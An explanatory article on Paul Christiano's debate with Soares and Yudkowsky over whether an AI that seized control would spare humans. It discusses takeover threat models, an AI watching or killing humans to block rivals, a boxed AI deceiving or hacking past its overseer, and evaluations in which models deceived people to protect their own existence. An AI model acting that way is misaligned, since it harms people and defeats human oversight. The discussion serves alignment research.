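# Paul Christiano's view that an unaligned AI might be slightly kind to humans

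## The claim, and what it would cost an AI to spare humans

Paul Christiano is an American researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He thinks an unaligned AI could take control of the world, and that this would be a disaster, but he doubts it would be almost certain to kill everyone. In 2023 he wrote that the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover was more like 50% than 99%. His main reason is that letting humans live would take only a tiny share of what a very powerful AI could own. Even a very weak concern for humans might therefore be enough for it to spare them, or a small payment from somebody else who cared.

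Christiano argues mostly with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and Soares is its president. They wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. According to a critical review, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, they find this thesis about as obvious as the fact that a human would lose to the chess program Stockfish.

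Christiano is not optimistic about AI in general. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduces him as head of the Alignment Research Center, who previously led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and, before that, alignment work at OpenAI. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he warns of a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Whether humans lose control is a separate question from what an AI in control would do with the people still alive.

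An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world and humans cannot take control back. Extinction is the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is any permanent ruin of humanity's future, whether or not anybody dies. So a takeover could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Christiano, Soares and Yudkowsky all want to prevent a takeover, but they disagree about how likely humans would be to survive one.

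### From the 2022 lists to the 2023 comments

Christiano set out this view piecemeal, mostly in replies to other people. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and Christiano (2022) responded in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that the catastrophe may well look like an abrupt coup. He also agrees that humans would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere.

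The disagreements are largely about how sure Yudkowsky is. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures before the first attempt that has to succeed. He thinks doom is very unlikely to come from a single failure in which one AI suddenly builds nanotechnology that no other system could have come close to building. He also calls Yudkowsky wildly overconfident that AI systems will think in very alien ways.

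Neither list contains an argument that an unaligned AI might be kind. But in a comment below the post, Christiano put the risk of losing control of the universe by this route closer to 20% than 99.99%. He put the risk of extinction a bit lower still, but did not explain why.

Christiano explained his view in 2023, in long comments under two posts by Soares. One comment is mainly about whether minds in general tend to care a little about weaker ones. The other is about how much an AI would lose by sparing humans, and it replies to a post in which Soares argued that an AI that did not care about humans at all would kill everybody.

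### Soares on a wholly indifferent AI

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) says he thinks an AI has several reasons to go out of its way to kill people, contrary to the common hope that it might leave them alone because it has none.

Soares recalls, from a calculation he admits he has not redone for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of collecting a day's sunlight on a square metre. That energy would help an AI that wants distant galaxies reach them sooner, which matters because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies permanently out of reach. Although the Sun and the asteroids hold far more energy than the forests, an indifferent AI would harvest the biosphere as well, as long as doing so yields more energy than it uses.

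An AI can also kill everyone without attacking anyone directly. If it encloses the Sun in a Dyson sphere (a shell of collectors that catches a star's whole output) or takes the Sun apart, Earth freezes.

An AI would also have a strategic reason not to spare humans, because after building one superintelligence they could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks it would be easier to take humans apart than to watch all of them indefinitely while they look for ways around the monitoring.

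Soares responds to the point that people have not wiped out cows by citing horses, whose numbers fell dramatically once cars could do their work. The horses that remain are still around because some people enjoy having them. Soares grants that an AI that enjoyed having humans around would spare them too, but he thinks nobody knows how to build one.

That concession limits the argument to an AI that is, in Soares's words, "truly indifferent" to humanity and to sentient life generally. When readers took it to cover more, he added a sentence at the top of the post stating this limit. He repeated in the comments that "we will probably all die" needs a further premise, namely that AI is unlikely to care about humans at all. He holds that premise firmly, writing that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem, but he offers only search terms for it there,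 not an argument.

Few people have disputed the argument within its limit. Ryan Greenblatt, who is much closer to Christiano on the odds of survival, accepts it in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He agrees that if AIs held effectively all power and had neither concern for humans nor outside incentives to keep them alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industry. Christiano also thinks this could happen, but he considers it less likely than several other ways humans could die after a takeover, because he doubts that AIs would be indifferent.

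### What sparing humans costs

Christiano opens his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* by asking how many more resources an AI gets by killing humans. He guesses between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

Nearly all of what an AI would lose by sparing humans comes from delay. Christiano expects AI-run industry to grow rapidly after a takeover, which at full speed would wreck the human habitat and kill a great many people as a side effect. He considers this much more important than the Dyson sphere, and easier to believe. To keep Earth livable, the AI would have to expand a little more slowly. The faster everything else is moving, the shorter the delay, and he guesses it would be closer to a month than a year. With the more explosive growth that he associates with MIRI, and finds implausible, it would be hours or days.

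A rough calculation, which is not Christiano's own, shows why a month costs so little. Suppose that cosmic expansion removes the reachable galaxies over something like ten billion years. A month's delay then forfeits about

(1/12) ÷ 10¹⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹²

of what the AI could otherwise have had, which lies between his two figures. A year's delay would forfeit 10⁻¹⁰, and a day's about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

The other items on Soares's list are smaller. Christiano considers the energy in the biosphere negligible compared with the delay. He also says that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans, including the danger of a rival, to well below one in a billion. Carl Shulman, another researcher who writes about AI risk, gave the example of assigning several superintelligent AI police officers to every living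 human, which would take little energy compared with what the humans' own bodies use. This seems a good answer to Soares if the AI is already secure, but it is a poor one if the AI is weak and still fighting for control. Christiano himself says that killing most humans might be the easiest way for such an AI to win.

Greenblatt's later figures are close to Christiano's. He expects that sparing humans would delay the AIs by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and would take well below a billionth of the resources they will eventually reach. The amount depends on how the AIs spare humans. Preserving Earth as a planet with oceans and forests would take the most, though probably still under a billionth. Boiling the oceans and keeping people alive in a shelter would take less. Scanning human brains and running the people as software ("uploads") would take the least, perhaps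 around a trillionth. An AI that used only this minimum might therefore spare humans in a form that many of them would not call survival, and Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would object to it on reflection.

All of these are guesses, and both men say so. Soares, for his part, did not dispute the figures when he replied to Christiano.

### When an AI would pay

Christiano illustrates how small a trillionth is using humanity's own budget. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of that is about $100 from all of humanity combined. He thinks most human societies would willingly spend far more than that on many things they care about only slightly, such as preserving the environment, not killing strangers, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are pretty sure do not exist.

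He has a name for the kind of slight concern that matters here. Kindness, in his sense, is caring, however little, that weak agents who already exist get what they want. An agent's level of kindness is the share of its resources that it would spend on such agents. Write *k* for that share, and *c* for the share that sparing humans costs. An AI with no stronger motive either way spares them if

*k* > *c*.

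Christiano believes that humans would collectively give well over a millionth of their resources to whatever weak agents happen to exist, so *k* = 10⁻⁶ is a cautious figure for human-like kindness. An AI that kind would be willing to give a thousand times what is needed if sparing humans takes 10⁻⁹ of its resources, and a million times what is needed if it takes 10⁻¹². Scaled to the world economy, this is like being willing to spend $100 million a year on something that costs $100,000 in the first case and $100 in the second. An AI with *k* = 10⁻⁹ would be willing to give just enough in the first case and a thousand times enough in the second. With *k* = 10⁻¹², it would give too little in the first case and just enough in the second.

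Soares more or less accepts this conditional. In the other 2023 exchange, he acknowledged that if an AI spent one trillionth of its resources fulfilling the preferences of existing weak agents "in precisely the right way", current humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He disputes whether *k* would be that high and whether the AI would fulfill those preferences in the right way.

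In the inequality, *k* measures what the AI would actually give up to spare humans, and an AI may prefer that humans exist without being willing to give up anything for them. One commenter on Redwood Research's notes grants that most AIs would choose a universe with humans over an otherwise identical one without them. But he points out that the same AI might still prefer one more solar system's worth of computers to a solar system with humans in it. A billionth of several billion galaxies is several galaxies, which is a large sacrifice for an agent that compares absolute quantities. For such an agent, *k* is effectively zero, even if it sincerely likes humans when keeping them requires no sacrifice.

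Humans may also have to share the resources an AI devotes to kindness, since kindness covers weak agents of every sort. If the AI devoted 10⁻⁶ of its resources to kindness and humans were one of a thousand groups with equal claims, they would get 10⁻⁹, which equals the upper estimate of the share needed to spare them. Christiano's margins are wide enough to allow for some sharing, but not an unlimited amount.

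Impatience, which both Christiano and Greenblatt mention, could be a bigger problem, because it increases an AI's loss from delay. The estimate of *c* assumes that a month's delay matters to an AI only because of the galaxies it loses. If the AI instead discounts the future at 5% a year, as a human investor might, a month's delay loses it about 0.4% (4 × 10⁻³) of everything it values. A kindness of 10⁻⁶ is then too small by a factor of about four thousand, and would be enough only if the discount rate were below roughly 0.001% a year. Greenblatt replies that very impatient AIs are less likely to take over, since they gain less from a reward that arrives late and have more reason to accept a deal from humans. That lowers the overall risk from impatient AIs, but it doesn't make one that has taken over any more likely to spare humans.

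Greenblatt describes two more ways a small motive could fail. If several AIs are racing one another, any one of them could lose a large part of its share through a short delay. An AI might also never get around to acting on the motive. He notes that human organisations basically never do a good job of tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. He thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might handle them better, and that plain neglect is plausible but unlikely.

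### Bernard Arnault's $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not spare Earth just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. It would also have to want to. He was answering people who favour building AI as fast as possible, some of whom say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius 6.4 × 10⁶ metres at a distance of 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, so it catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. An AI that built a Dyson sphere and left a hole for Earth would give up that fraction of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of $170 billion, the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is $77.18, which he could send to anyone without noticing but does not.

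In terms of the inequality, Yudkowsky is saying that however small *c* is, it still exceeds a *k* of zero. In a follow-up, he explains that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but whether he does depends almost entirely on his wanting to and very little on his having $170 billion. Random generosity wouldn't help either, because Arnault would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more possible things than that to spend $77 on.

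Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about humans, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs around 800 gigawatts, a few millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

Arnault is an odd example of how the very rich behave, as commenters below the post said. He has given something like $100 million to charity, about 0.06% of $170 billion. That is over a million times the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth, so anybody who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. One commenter added that billions of people could ask Arnault for money, and giving each of them $77 would cost over $600 billion, more than he has, whereas the AI has only one Earth to spare. Another thought it mattered that humans would be asking to keep something they already have. These are fair complaints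 about the example, but they don't refute the logical point, because each depends on a reason why Arnault might want to pay.

Christiano does not rely only on how few resources an AI would need to spare humans, so the analogy does not refute him. It does show how much his argument depends on the AI having a motive to spare them. The estimates make the resources to be gained such a weak reason for killing humans that almost any other motive would outweigh it. Christiano offers two possible motives for sparing them: the AI might care slightly about humans itself, or others might give it an incentive to do so. He also says explicitly that an AI with a tiny preference for humans to be dead could act on it with just as few resources.

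## Whether an unaligned AI would care slightly about humans

Christiano gave his main reason for thinking that *k* is above zero in one of his 2023 comments. Soares had argued that the wish for a universe where many kinds of beings flourish is a human value, which an AI will not acquire just by being smart. Christiano objected only to an idea he saw behind this argument, that an AI would care so little about the people already alive that it would use them for their atoms.

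### What counts as kindness

Christiano concedes that "kindness" is not a great term, and uses cows to explain what he means. People have opinions about how cows should look, and if they cared only about that, well-designed cow-shaped objects would satisfy them better than cows do. But people also care a little about whether real cows get what the cows want, and would rather not do anything to them that the cows would find perverse if they understood it. When people kill cows, they do it because they gain something substantial.

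Kindness in this sense is narrower than altruism. An altruist who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible might replace existing people with happier ones, which would not be kind. Kindness this slight also falls far short of alignment, since an AI that devoted a billionth of its resources to it would use the rest for its own goals. Christiano sets aside AIs that are spiteful or have some other strong preference incompatible with human survival.

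### The argument from the human case

Christiano interprets Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% confident that an AI's kindness would be below one trillionth, and perhaps exactly zero. Soares replied that he hadn't really tried to quantify his confidence and wasn't sure he would go above 90%. Christiano puts the kindness of humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, above one millionth. Anyone who shares that 90% confidence must therefore expect AIs to be at least a million times less kind than humans, and Christiano asks what makes humans so unusual.

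He thinks messy minds are more likely to contain some kindness. Human preferences are diverse and vary within a single person, and the more separate preferences a mind has, the more chances there are for one of them to be kind. A small calculation, which is not Christiano's own, shows how much this could matter. If a mind has *N* independent preferences of equal weight, and each has a probability *p* of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is

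1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−*Np*).

If an AI has a trillion independent preferences, and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind to humans, the chance that at least one is kind is about 63%. But if those preferences come from only a thousand independent sources, and all the preferences from one source are kind or unkind together, the chance falls to one in a billion. An AI's preferences all come from one training process, and nobody knows how independent they would be.

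Selection would not remove such slight kindness, because a mind that gives up a trillionth of its resources does almost exactly as well as one that gives up nothing. Whether a mind has the trait therefore depends on accidents of how it develops. Christiano thinks some accidents of AI training favour kindness. Developers train models to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and then reward the models for behaviour that people like. Being kind to humans is a very good strategy throughout training. He considers these influences stronger, on the face of it, than the ones that made humans kind.

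Christiano accepts that the counterarguments could lower the chance of an AI being slightly kind to about 50%, or somewhat less, but says that "~0% seems like a joke".

### Whether humans are a fluke

One objection is that human kindness is an evolutionary accident. People may be kind to strangers and animals because instincts meant for babies and relatives misfire, or because a genome is too small to specify exactly whom to care about. Christiano answers that AI training will misfire too, and he has seen no persuasive argument that only evolution's misfires would produce kindness. Humans can easily tell relatives from strangers and the powerful from the weak, and they still care a little about all of them. He gives a similar answer to those who credit culture, since moral norms have led people to care about creatures that took no part in making the norms. The fact that nobody knows how to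 align an AI doesn't show that it would be unkind, because nobody was trying to make humans kind either.

Another worry is that humans ask whether AIs will be kind only because humans happen to be kind. Every species has quirks, and a species that expected its AIs to share them would usually be wrong. Christiano agrees that expecting AIs to like art would be this kind of mistake, since humans would ask about art only because they happen to like it. But any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will spare it, even if the species itself isn't kind.

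The evidence for kindness still comes from only one case. Christiano answers that the theoretical reasons for expecting kindness to be rare are even weaker, since they rest on guesses about which minds training tends to produce. This seems right as an argument against near-certainty that an AI wouldn't be kind, but it helps little in choosing between a probability of, say, 10% and 60%.

Christiano summarises Yudkowsky's long explanation of why humans are special as a list of about ten contingencies. These include that humans needed to trade favours, were not smart enough to track favours and kinship explicitly, used empathy to model one another, and developed religions and a belief in objective morality. As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky gives aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and AIs approximately no chance. Christiano thinks the list is evidence against humans being special.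 If ten separate things each made humans somewhat kinder, other minds will probably have their own mix of things that make them kinder, and the sum of many independent contributions varies less, relative to its size, than any one of them.

Whether that argument works depends on how the causes of kindness combine. If they add up, the total of ten independent causes of similar size varies about a third as much, relative to its average, as a single cause does (1/√10 ≈ 0.32), and humans are unlikely to be an extreme case. If kindness requires all ten, and each independently has even odds of being present, only one mind in 1,024 turns out kind. Christiano says the causes look additive, and he seems to be right about most of them, since it is hard to see why empathy would have no effect without religion. But this supports only the claim about evolved species. An AI may have none of the ten causes,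 in which case the argument depends on the imitation and rewards in its training.

Christiano found it a compelling objection that developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, which could eventually remove any kindness it started with. Evolution, by contrast, shaped humans while they were fairly stupid, and had mostly finished by the time they could reason their way past their instincts. Christiano replied that training would do this only if kindness were a disadvantage, though he agreed that enough training on cases where kindness is a serious liability would remove it. One commenter, whom Christiano had persuaded that evolved aliens have a somewhat better than 5% chance of being kind, still expected AIs not to be, partly because of this objection. The commenter wrote that an AI might behave kindly and understand kindness perfectly well without valuing it.

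In a later discussion of the exchange, a commenter argued that competition for resources among AIs after a takeover would also wear away tiny amounts of caring, unless the AIs learned to coordinate early on. Giving up a billionth of its resources each generation would barely matter to an AI, since its descendants would be only 0.1% behind after a million generations. But a rival could exploit the delay that caring for humans would cause early on.

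Other commenters doubted that humans are a reassuring example. One pointed out that humanity has produced both Gandhi and Hitler, and that millions of people with ordinary views went along with each. Another noted that people spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs than on protecting animals. People could still be well over one-millionth kind, but both facts show how little that kindness protects others against a stronger motive. Farmers would lose most of their income by sparing their cattle, whereas an AI would lose almost nothing by sparing humans. The wild species that people have wiped out while clearing land are a harder case for Christiano, because saving some of them would have required very little.

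### Caring about humans in the wrong way

Soares mostly argues that the kindness an AI ended up with would not do humans much good. He calls it "pseudokindness" to avoid the warm associations of "kindness", and says there are many ways to satisfy the preferences of weak agents. An AI might grant humans any wish within a small budget, so that only people who chose their wishes very carefully survived. He also asks what the AI would do with a baby, whose preferences don't amount to a plan for its life. Humans would do well if the AI followed their extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer, but Soares considers this a narrow target among the many things that could count as caring.

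He doubts that even humans are pseudokind. He guesses that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than fulfil its existing desires. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. If he is right, humans, the only observed case supporting Christiano's argument, are not an example of pseudokindness.

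Christiano thinks this misdescribes ordinary people. If they were trying to help some creatures and the creatures hated the help, most people would try something else. He allows that some utilitarians might press on, but says they are unusual. In his view, respecting somebody's preferences normally includes respecting their autonomy, and an AI can notice that people don't want to die without working out their extrapolated volition. Another commenter asked why an AI that feared getting human preferences wrong couldn't just leave people alone. Vladimir Nesov, also commenting, suggested non-intervention as a first approximation to pseudokindness, but noted that a group left alone can still ruin itself.

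Soares answered that he was imagining creatures with inconsistent preferences who, instead of objecting, agree to every step and end up somewhere they would never have chosen. He compared them to teenagers who could permanently commit themselves to their current philosophy. But he said the conversation was moving him "somewhat" towards expecting a random unaligned AI to keep humans around and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them. He remained much more sceptical that it would do right by them in any intuitively reasonable way.

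Christiano has the stronger argument about whether humans would survive, because humans want to stay alive under nearly every interpretation of what they want. Soares's doubts about whether survivors would have a life they would recognise as good are harder to answer, because that depends heavily on the details of the AI's concern for them.

Yudkowsky and Soares develop these doubts in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They suppose that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" among millions or billions of others, and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. They still expect a bad outcome. The AI might count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous kind. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or put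 digitised people in a simulation where whoever first masters the system becomes dictator permanently. These are illustrations, not forecasts, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI would never come to care in any such way.

They also argue that preferences distort one another. People who want to preserve nature might still give anaesthetic to the prey of flesh-eating larvae, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said that humans cared a little about wolves but more about something that was not quite a wolf, so they bred dogs. The comparison is good, but wolves still exist, and some people work hard to protect them. That is roughly what Christiano would predict from a species with many different preferences.

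### Whether kindness would survive reflection

Oliver Habryka, who also replied to Christiano in 2023, was willing to suppose that an AI of roughly human ability might be kind, though he thought it unlikely. He did not expect the kindness to last, because the AI would rethink its concepts as it became vastly more capable, and might find that "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preferences" were all confused. It might see no reason to favour the minds that happen to exist over better ones it could create, or it might care about some idealised human that no living person resembles. Habryka compared this to the way people stopped caring about the gods in the sky because they came to think the gods were not a real thing to care about, rather than because they became harsher.

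Christiano took this to be a prediction that thoughtful minds become so impartial between existing and possible creatures that they spare nothing for the existing ones, and said that most people are not like that. He does not believe humans would give up 99% of their kindness to existing agents if they had long enough to think. Greenblatt agreed, saying that after reflection he might be willing to shut down copies of himself in favour of something better, but would probably still keep alive other people who objected to dying.

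Habryka said that this missed the point, because everybody will endorse the values they reach by their own reflection but may not endorse those an AI reaches, or even those another human reaches. Another commenter argued that an AI that started with any kindness would steer its own development towards something recognisably kind. That is a reasonable reply to the worry that its values would change suddenly, but a weaker one to the worry that they would drift gradually, with each revision looking like an improvement to the AI making it. Habryka is very uncertain where his own reflection would lead. That seems a good reason to expect unpredictable results, but not to be confident that an AI that starts out caring about existing people will end up caring about none of them.

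### A small preference or a small share

Even an AI with a lasting preference for humans may act on a stronger preference instead, like the AI that would rather have one more solar system's worth of computers. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

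The disagreement is partly about the shape of an AI's preferences. Suppose it gives humans a share *x* of its resources and everything else 1 − *x*, and puts weights *w* and 1 − *w* on the two. If value rises in proportion to resources, it maximises

*wx* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*),

and the best *x* is zero whenever *w* is below one half. If each extra unit is worth less than the last, so that value rises with the logarithm of resources, it maximises

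*w* ln *x* + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *x*),

and the best *x* is exactly *w*. A weight of one billionth earns humans nothing in the first case and a billionth of everything in the second.

Greenblatt answered that he was not assuming diminishing returns. He defines slight caring as being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, even after learning how enormous those resources are. He accepts that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would not keep humans, since it has no reason to favour whoever was using the matter before. But people often have other kinds of motives, he says, and even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

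The commenter thought this was a fair description of humans but a poor fit for a generic agent trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour). Greenblatt's definition clarifies what kind of caring Christiano's argument needs, but it can't show that an AI would have it. The galaxy example does support the argument, because it suggests that minds that otherwise care about quantities can still be reluctant to kill.

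### How current language models weigh human lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the preferences of 23 language models by having them choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world. They also varied the quantities of several kinds of goods, including human lives, and found that a logarithmic curve often fit the models' choices very well. An AI that valued resources this way and gave human welfare a small weight would give humans a small share, but choosing between quantities in a questionnaire is very different from deciding what to do with galaxies.

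OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. So it did value human lives, but in proportions nobody had intended, which fits Soares's argument about distorted caring as well as it fits Christiano's.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether such preferences are coherent. They took 100 of the same statements, wrote seven versions of each, ranging from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the sequences met this standard, and larger models did not reliably do better. Statements about life and species had the highest pass rate, 89% for models that reasoned before answering,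 and statements about personal freedom had the lowest, 39%. The low rate for personal freedom is a difficulty for Christiano, who relies on respect for autonomy to keep a kind AI from harming the people it means to help.

In some of the 150 simulated scenarios in *ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model could save people only by sacrificing itself, for example by diverting power to prevent an explosion and destroying its own system in the process. A grading model judged that GPT-5 consistently put human interests first in 84% of these scenarios. Where deceiving people would protect the model's own future, the figure was 52% in text alone and 62% with video. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 80% to 10% in text. A model that gives up its existence for strangers in most trials is behaving as though its kindness were far above one millionth, but both models did much worse when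 deception would protect them.

None of this settles how an AI able to take over would behave. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 75 model configurations, larger models agreed more closely with human moral preferences. Christiano would expect that from systems that learn by imitating people, but so would someone who thinks the models have only learned what people approve of. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cautions that morally appropriate answers are not evidence of an underlying morality. Soares makes the same point about helpfulness in the Clearer Thinking interview, arguing that an AI that cares about the right things would look the same as one whose odd drives happen to coincide with them in training. He therefore gives more weight to cases where an AI's behaviour contradicts its stated principles. When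 asked, chatbots will say that someone with symptoms of psychosis should be told to get some sleep, yet some have told such users that they were the chosen one. A forced-choice questionnaire records only the stated preference, so it cannot detect such a contradiction.

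## Whether trade could give an uncaring AI a reason to spare humans

Separately from his argument about kindness, Christiano argues that an AI that cared nothing for humans might still spare them if somebody paid it to. If *b* is the payment the AI expects, as a share of its own resources, then an AI with *k* = 0 spares humans when *b* > *c*. Since *c* is perhaps a billionth or less, even a poor or distant buyer might be able to offer enough. In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says that when so little is at stake, "random decision-theoretic arguments for cooperation are quite strong". He also warns against counting one motive twice, since part of human kindness may already be reasoning of this sort, such as asking how one would want to be treated if the positions were reversed.

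### Paying with human labour

Humans could offer to work for the AI in exchange for being spared. David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage seems to favour this, because it shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

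The law of comparative advantage assumes that both countries will go on existing. Suppose that Freedonia could instead seize Sylvania's farmland and use it to feed itself with 20 hours of work. That would save it six hours, compared with one hour from trade. Yudkowsky, like Soares, points to horses, whose work stopped being worth the cost of their hay. He also points to Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. Humans could survive by trading only if they produced more of what the AI values from Earth's sunlight than the AI could produce from it. Soares adds that a capable enough AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that doesn't need to be paid.

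This seems right about labour, but Shulman, who agrees with most of Christiano's comment, pointed to other things an AI might get from living humans, such as scientific knowledge and insurance against how other powerful beings might react to their deaths. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post developed the second idea, suggesting that an AI that expects to meet other AIs might spare its makers to show, using few resources, that it can be trusted. Others replied that those AIs would see nothing wrong in betraying a party too weak to bargain.

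### Selling humans to aliens

The AI might also sell humans to aliens. It could scan human brains before destroying them, store the scans using very few resources, and trade them to any alien civilisation it met later for resources it could use for its own goals. Soares finds this plausible, and Yudkowsky says he sometimes mentions it. When a commenter asked why aliens would want humans if the AI didn't, the suggested answer was that there may be many kinds of aliens, so some might care even if the average one does not.

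Soares still describes this outcome as the AI killing everyone. He compares being asked to mention it every time to being asked to add, when advising people to wear seat belts, that perhaps nobody can really die. The buyers might also want human minds for their own reasons, some of which would be unpleasant for the humans. People would survive in their own bodies only if the AI expected buyers to care about that and pay extra for it.

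### Trade between branches of the world

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other would do. The version most relevant here uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world keeps splitting into branches that no longer affect one another. In some branches humans may align their AI and end up with a large part of the universe, while in others an unaligned AI takes over. The successful humans could make some of whatever the unaligned AIs want, such as paperclips, but only for AIs that spare the humans in their own branches. An AI that predicted this and cared about paperclips in every branch would get more of them by sparing humans.

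As an illustration, suppose that humans succeed in 1% of branches and that sparing them costs an AI 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources, a figure borrowed from Earth's share of sunlight. Suppose also that the AI values resources equally in every branch. There are 99 failed branches for each successful one, so each successful branch must offer

99 × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁸

of its resources, or about one part in 22 million.

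The successful humans would want to make this trade only if they cared more about saving a populated Earth elsewhere than about having a few more planets themselves. Many people would care more about saving the populated Earth, but someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources would not want the trade, since it gives up more planets than it saves.

Habryka found this case for survival stronger than the one from kindness, but he noted that humans have nothing to bargain with unless they have some chance of ending up in control. In the illustration, the share they must offer is roughly *c* divided by the fraction of branches in which they succeed. The argument therefore gives the least reason to expect survival to people who are most pessimistic about alignment, who are also the most convinced that everyone will die.

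Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) doesn't require a specific trading partner. A big enough universe contains many agents that reason much as the AI does but have different goals. If the AI does a little to promote their goals, that is evidence that they are doing a little to promote its goals. The AI benefits only if these concessions help others far more than they hurt the agent making them. Sparing a species is a good candidate, and Christiano thinks ECL is enough to make an AI care "a tiny, tiny bit" about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilisation. Greenblatt also gives ECL as a main reason for expecting AIs to be slightly cooperative. Soares replied in the same discussion that ECL had looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he examined it closely, though he had not yet written up his reasons. An AI that considers only what its actions cause would ignore ECL.

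### Soares on what decision theory can buy

Soares objects to arguments of this sort most fully in his 2022 post *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Some decision theories tell an agent to take account of how others predict its choices, and Soares was answering people who thought an AI that followed such a theory would be friendly. He says such an agent cooperates only when cooperating gets it more of what it wants. If its partner is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the agent defects, because the rock will do the same thing either way.

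Soares argues that an AI has no reason to keep a bargain with humans who can't tell whether it will. He imagines a boxed AI that wants paperclips and offers a human half the universe for its freedom. The human studies its code, guesses that it has a 50% chance of keeping its promise, and releases it, because an expected quarter of the universe sounds better than anything the next AI would give. But the human would have made the same guess about an AI that was going to cheat, so the AI loses nothing by cheating and gets twice as many paperclips. A real trade would require the human to tell an honest AI from a cheat. Soares suspects that anyone who understood minds that well could build an aligned AI instead. He also thinks that in reality the AI would hack its way past the human.

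A commenter agreed with Soares that decision theory will not win humans a large share of the universe, but objected that his post spends much of its length on whether they could get half, when the dispute is about a share between a millionth and a trillionth. Soares concedes that a star is easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier than a star, and that kind aliens might conceivably trade for something small on humans' behalf. His argument seems to show that humans who lose control have little to bargain with. It is much weaker against the possibility that a rich buyer elsewhere, who understands the AI well, would bargain for them.

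Soares argues that people who want flourishing civilisations can create them with the fewest resources where an aligned AI is already in charge, so they have little reason to buy one from an AI that prefers paperclips. This argument holds for a buyer who wants as much flourishing as possible, but not for one who wants these particular humans to live.

### Rewarding AIs in simulations

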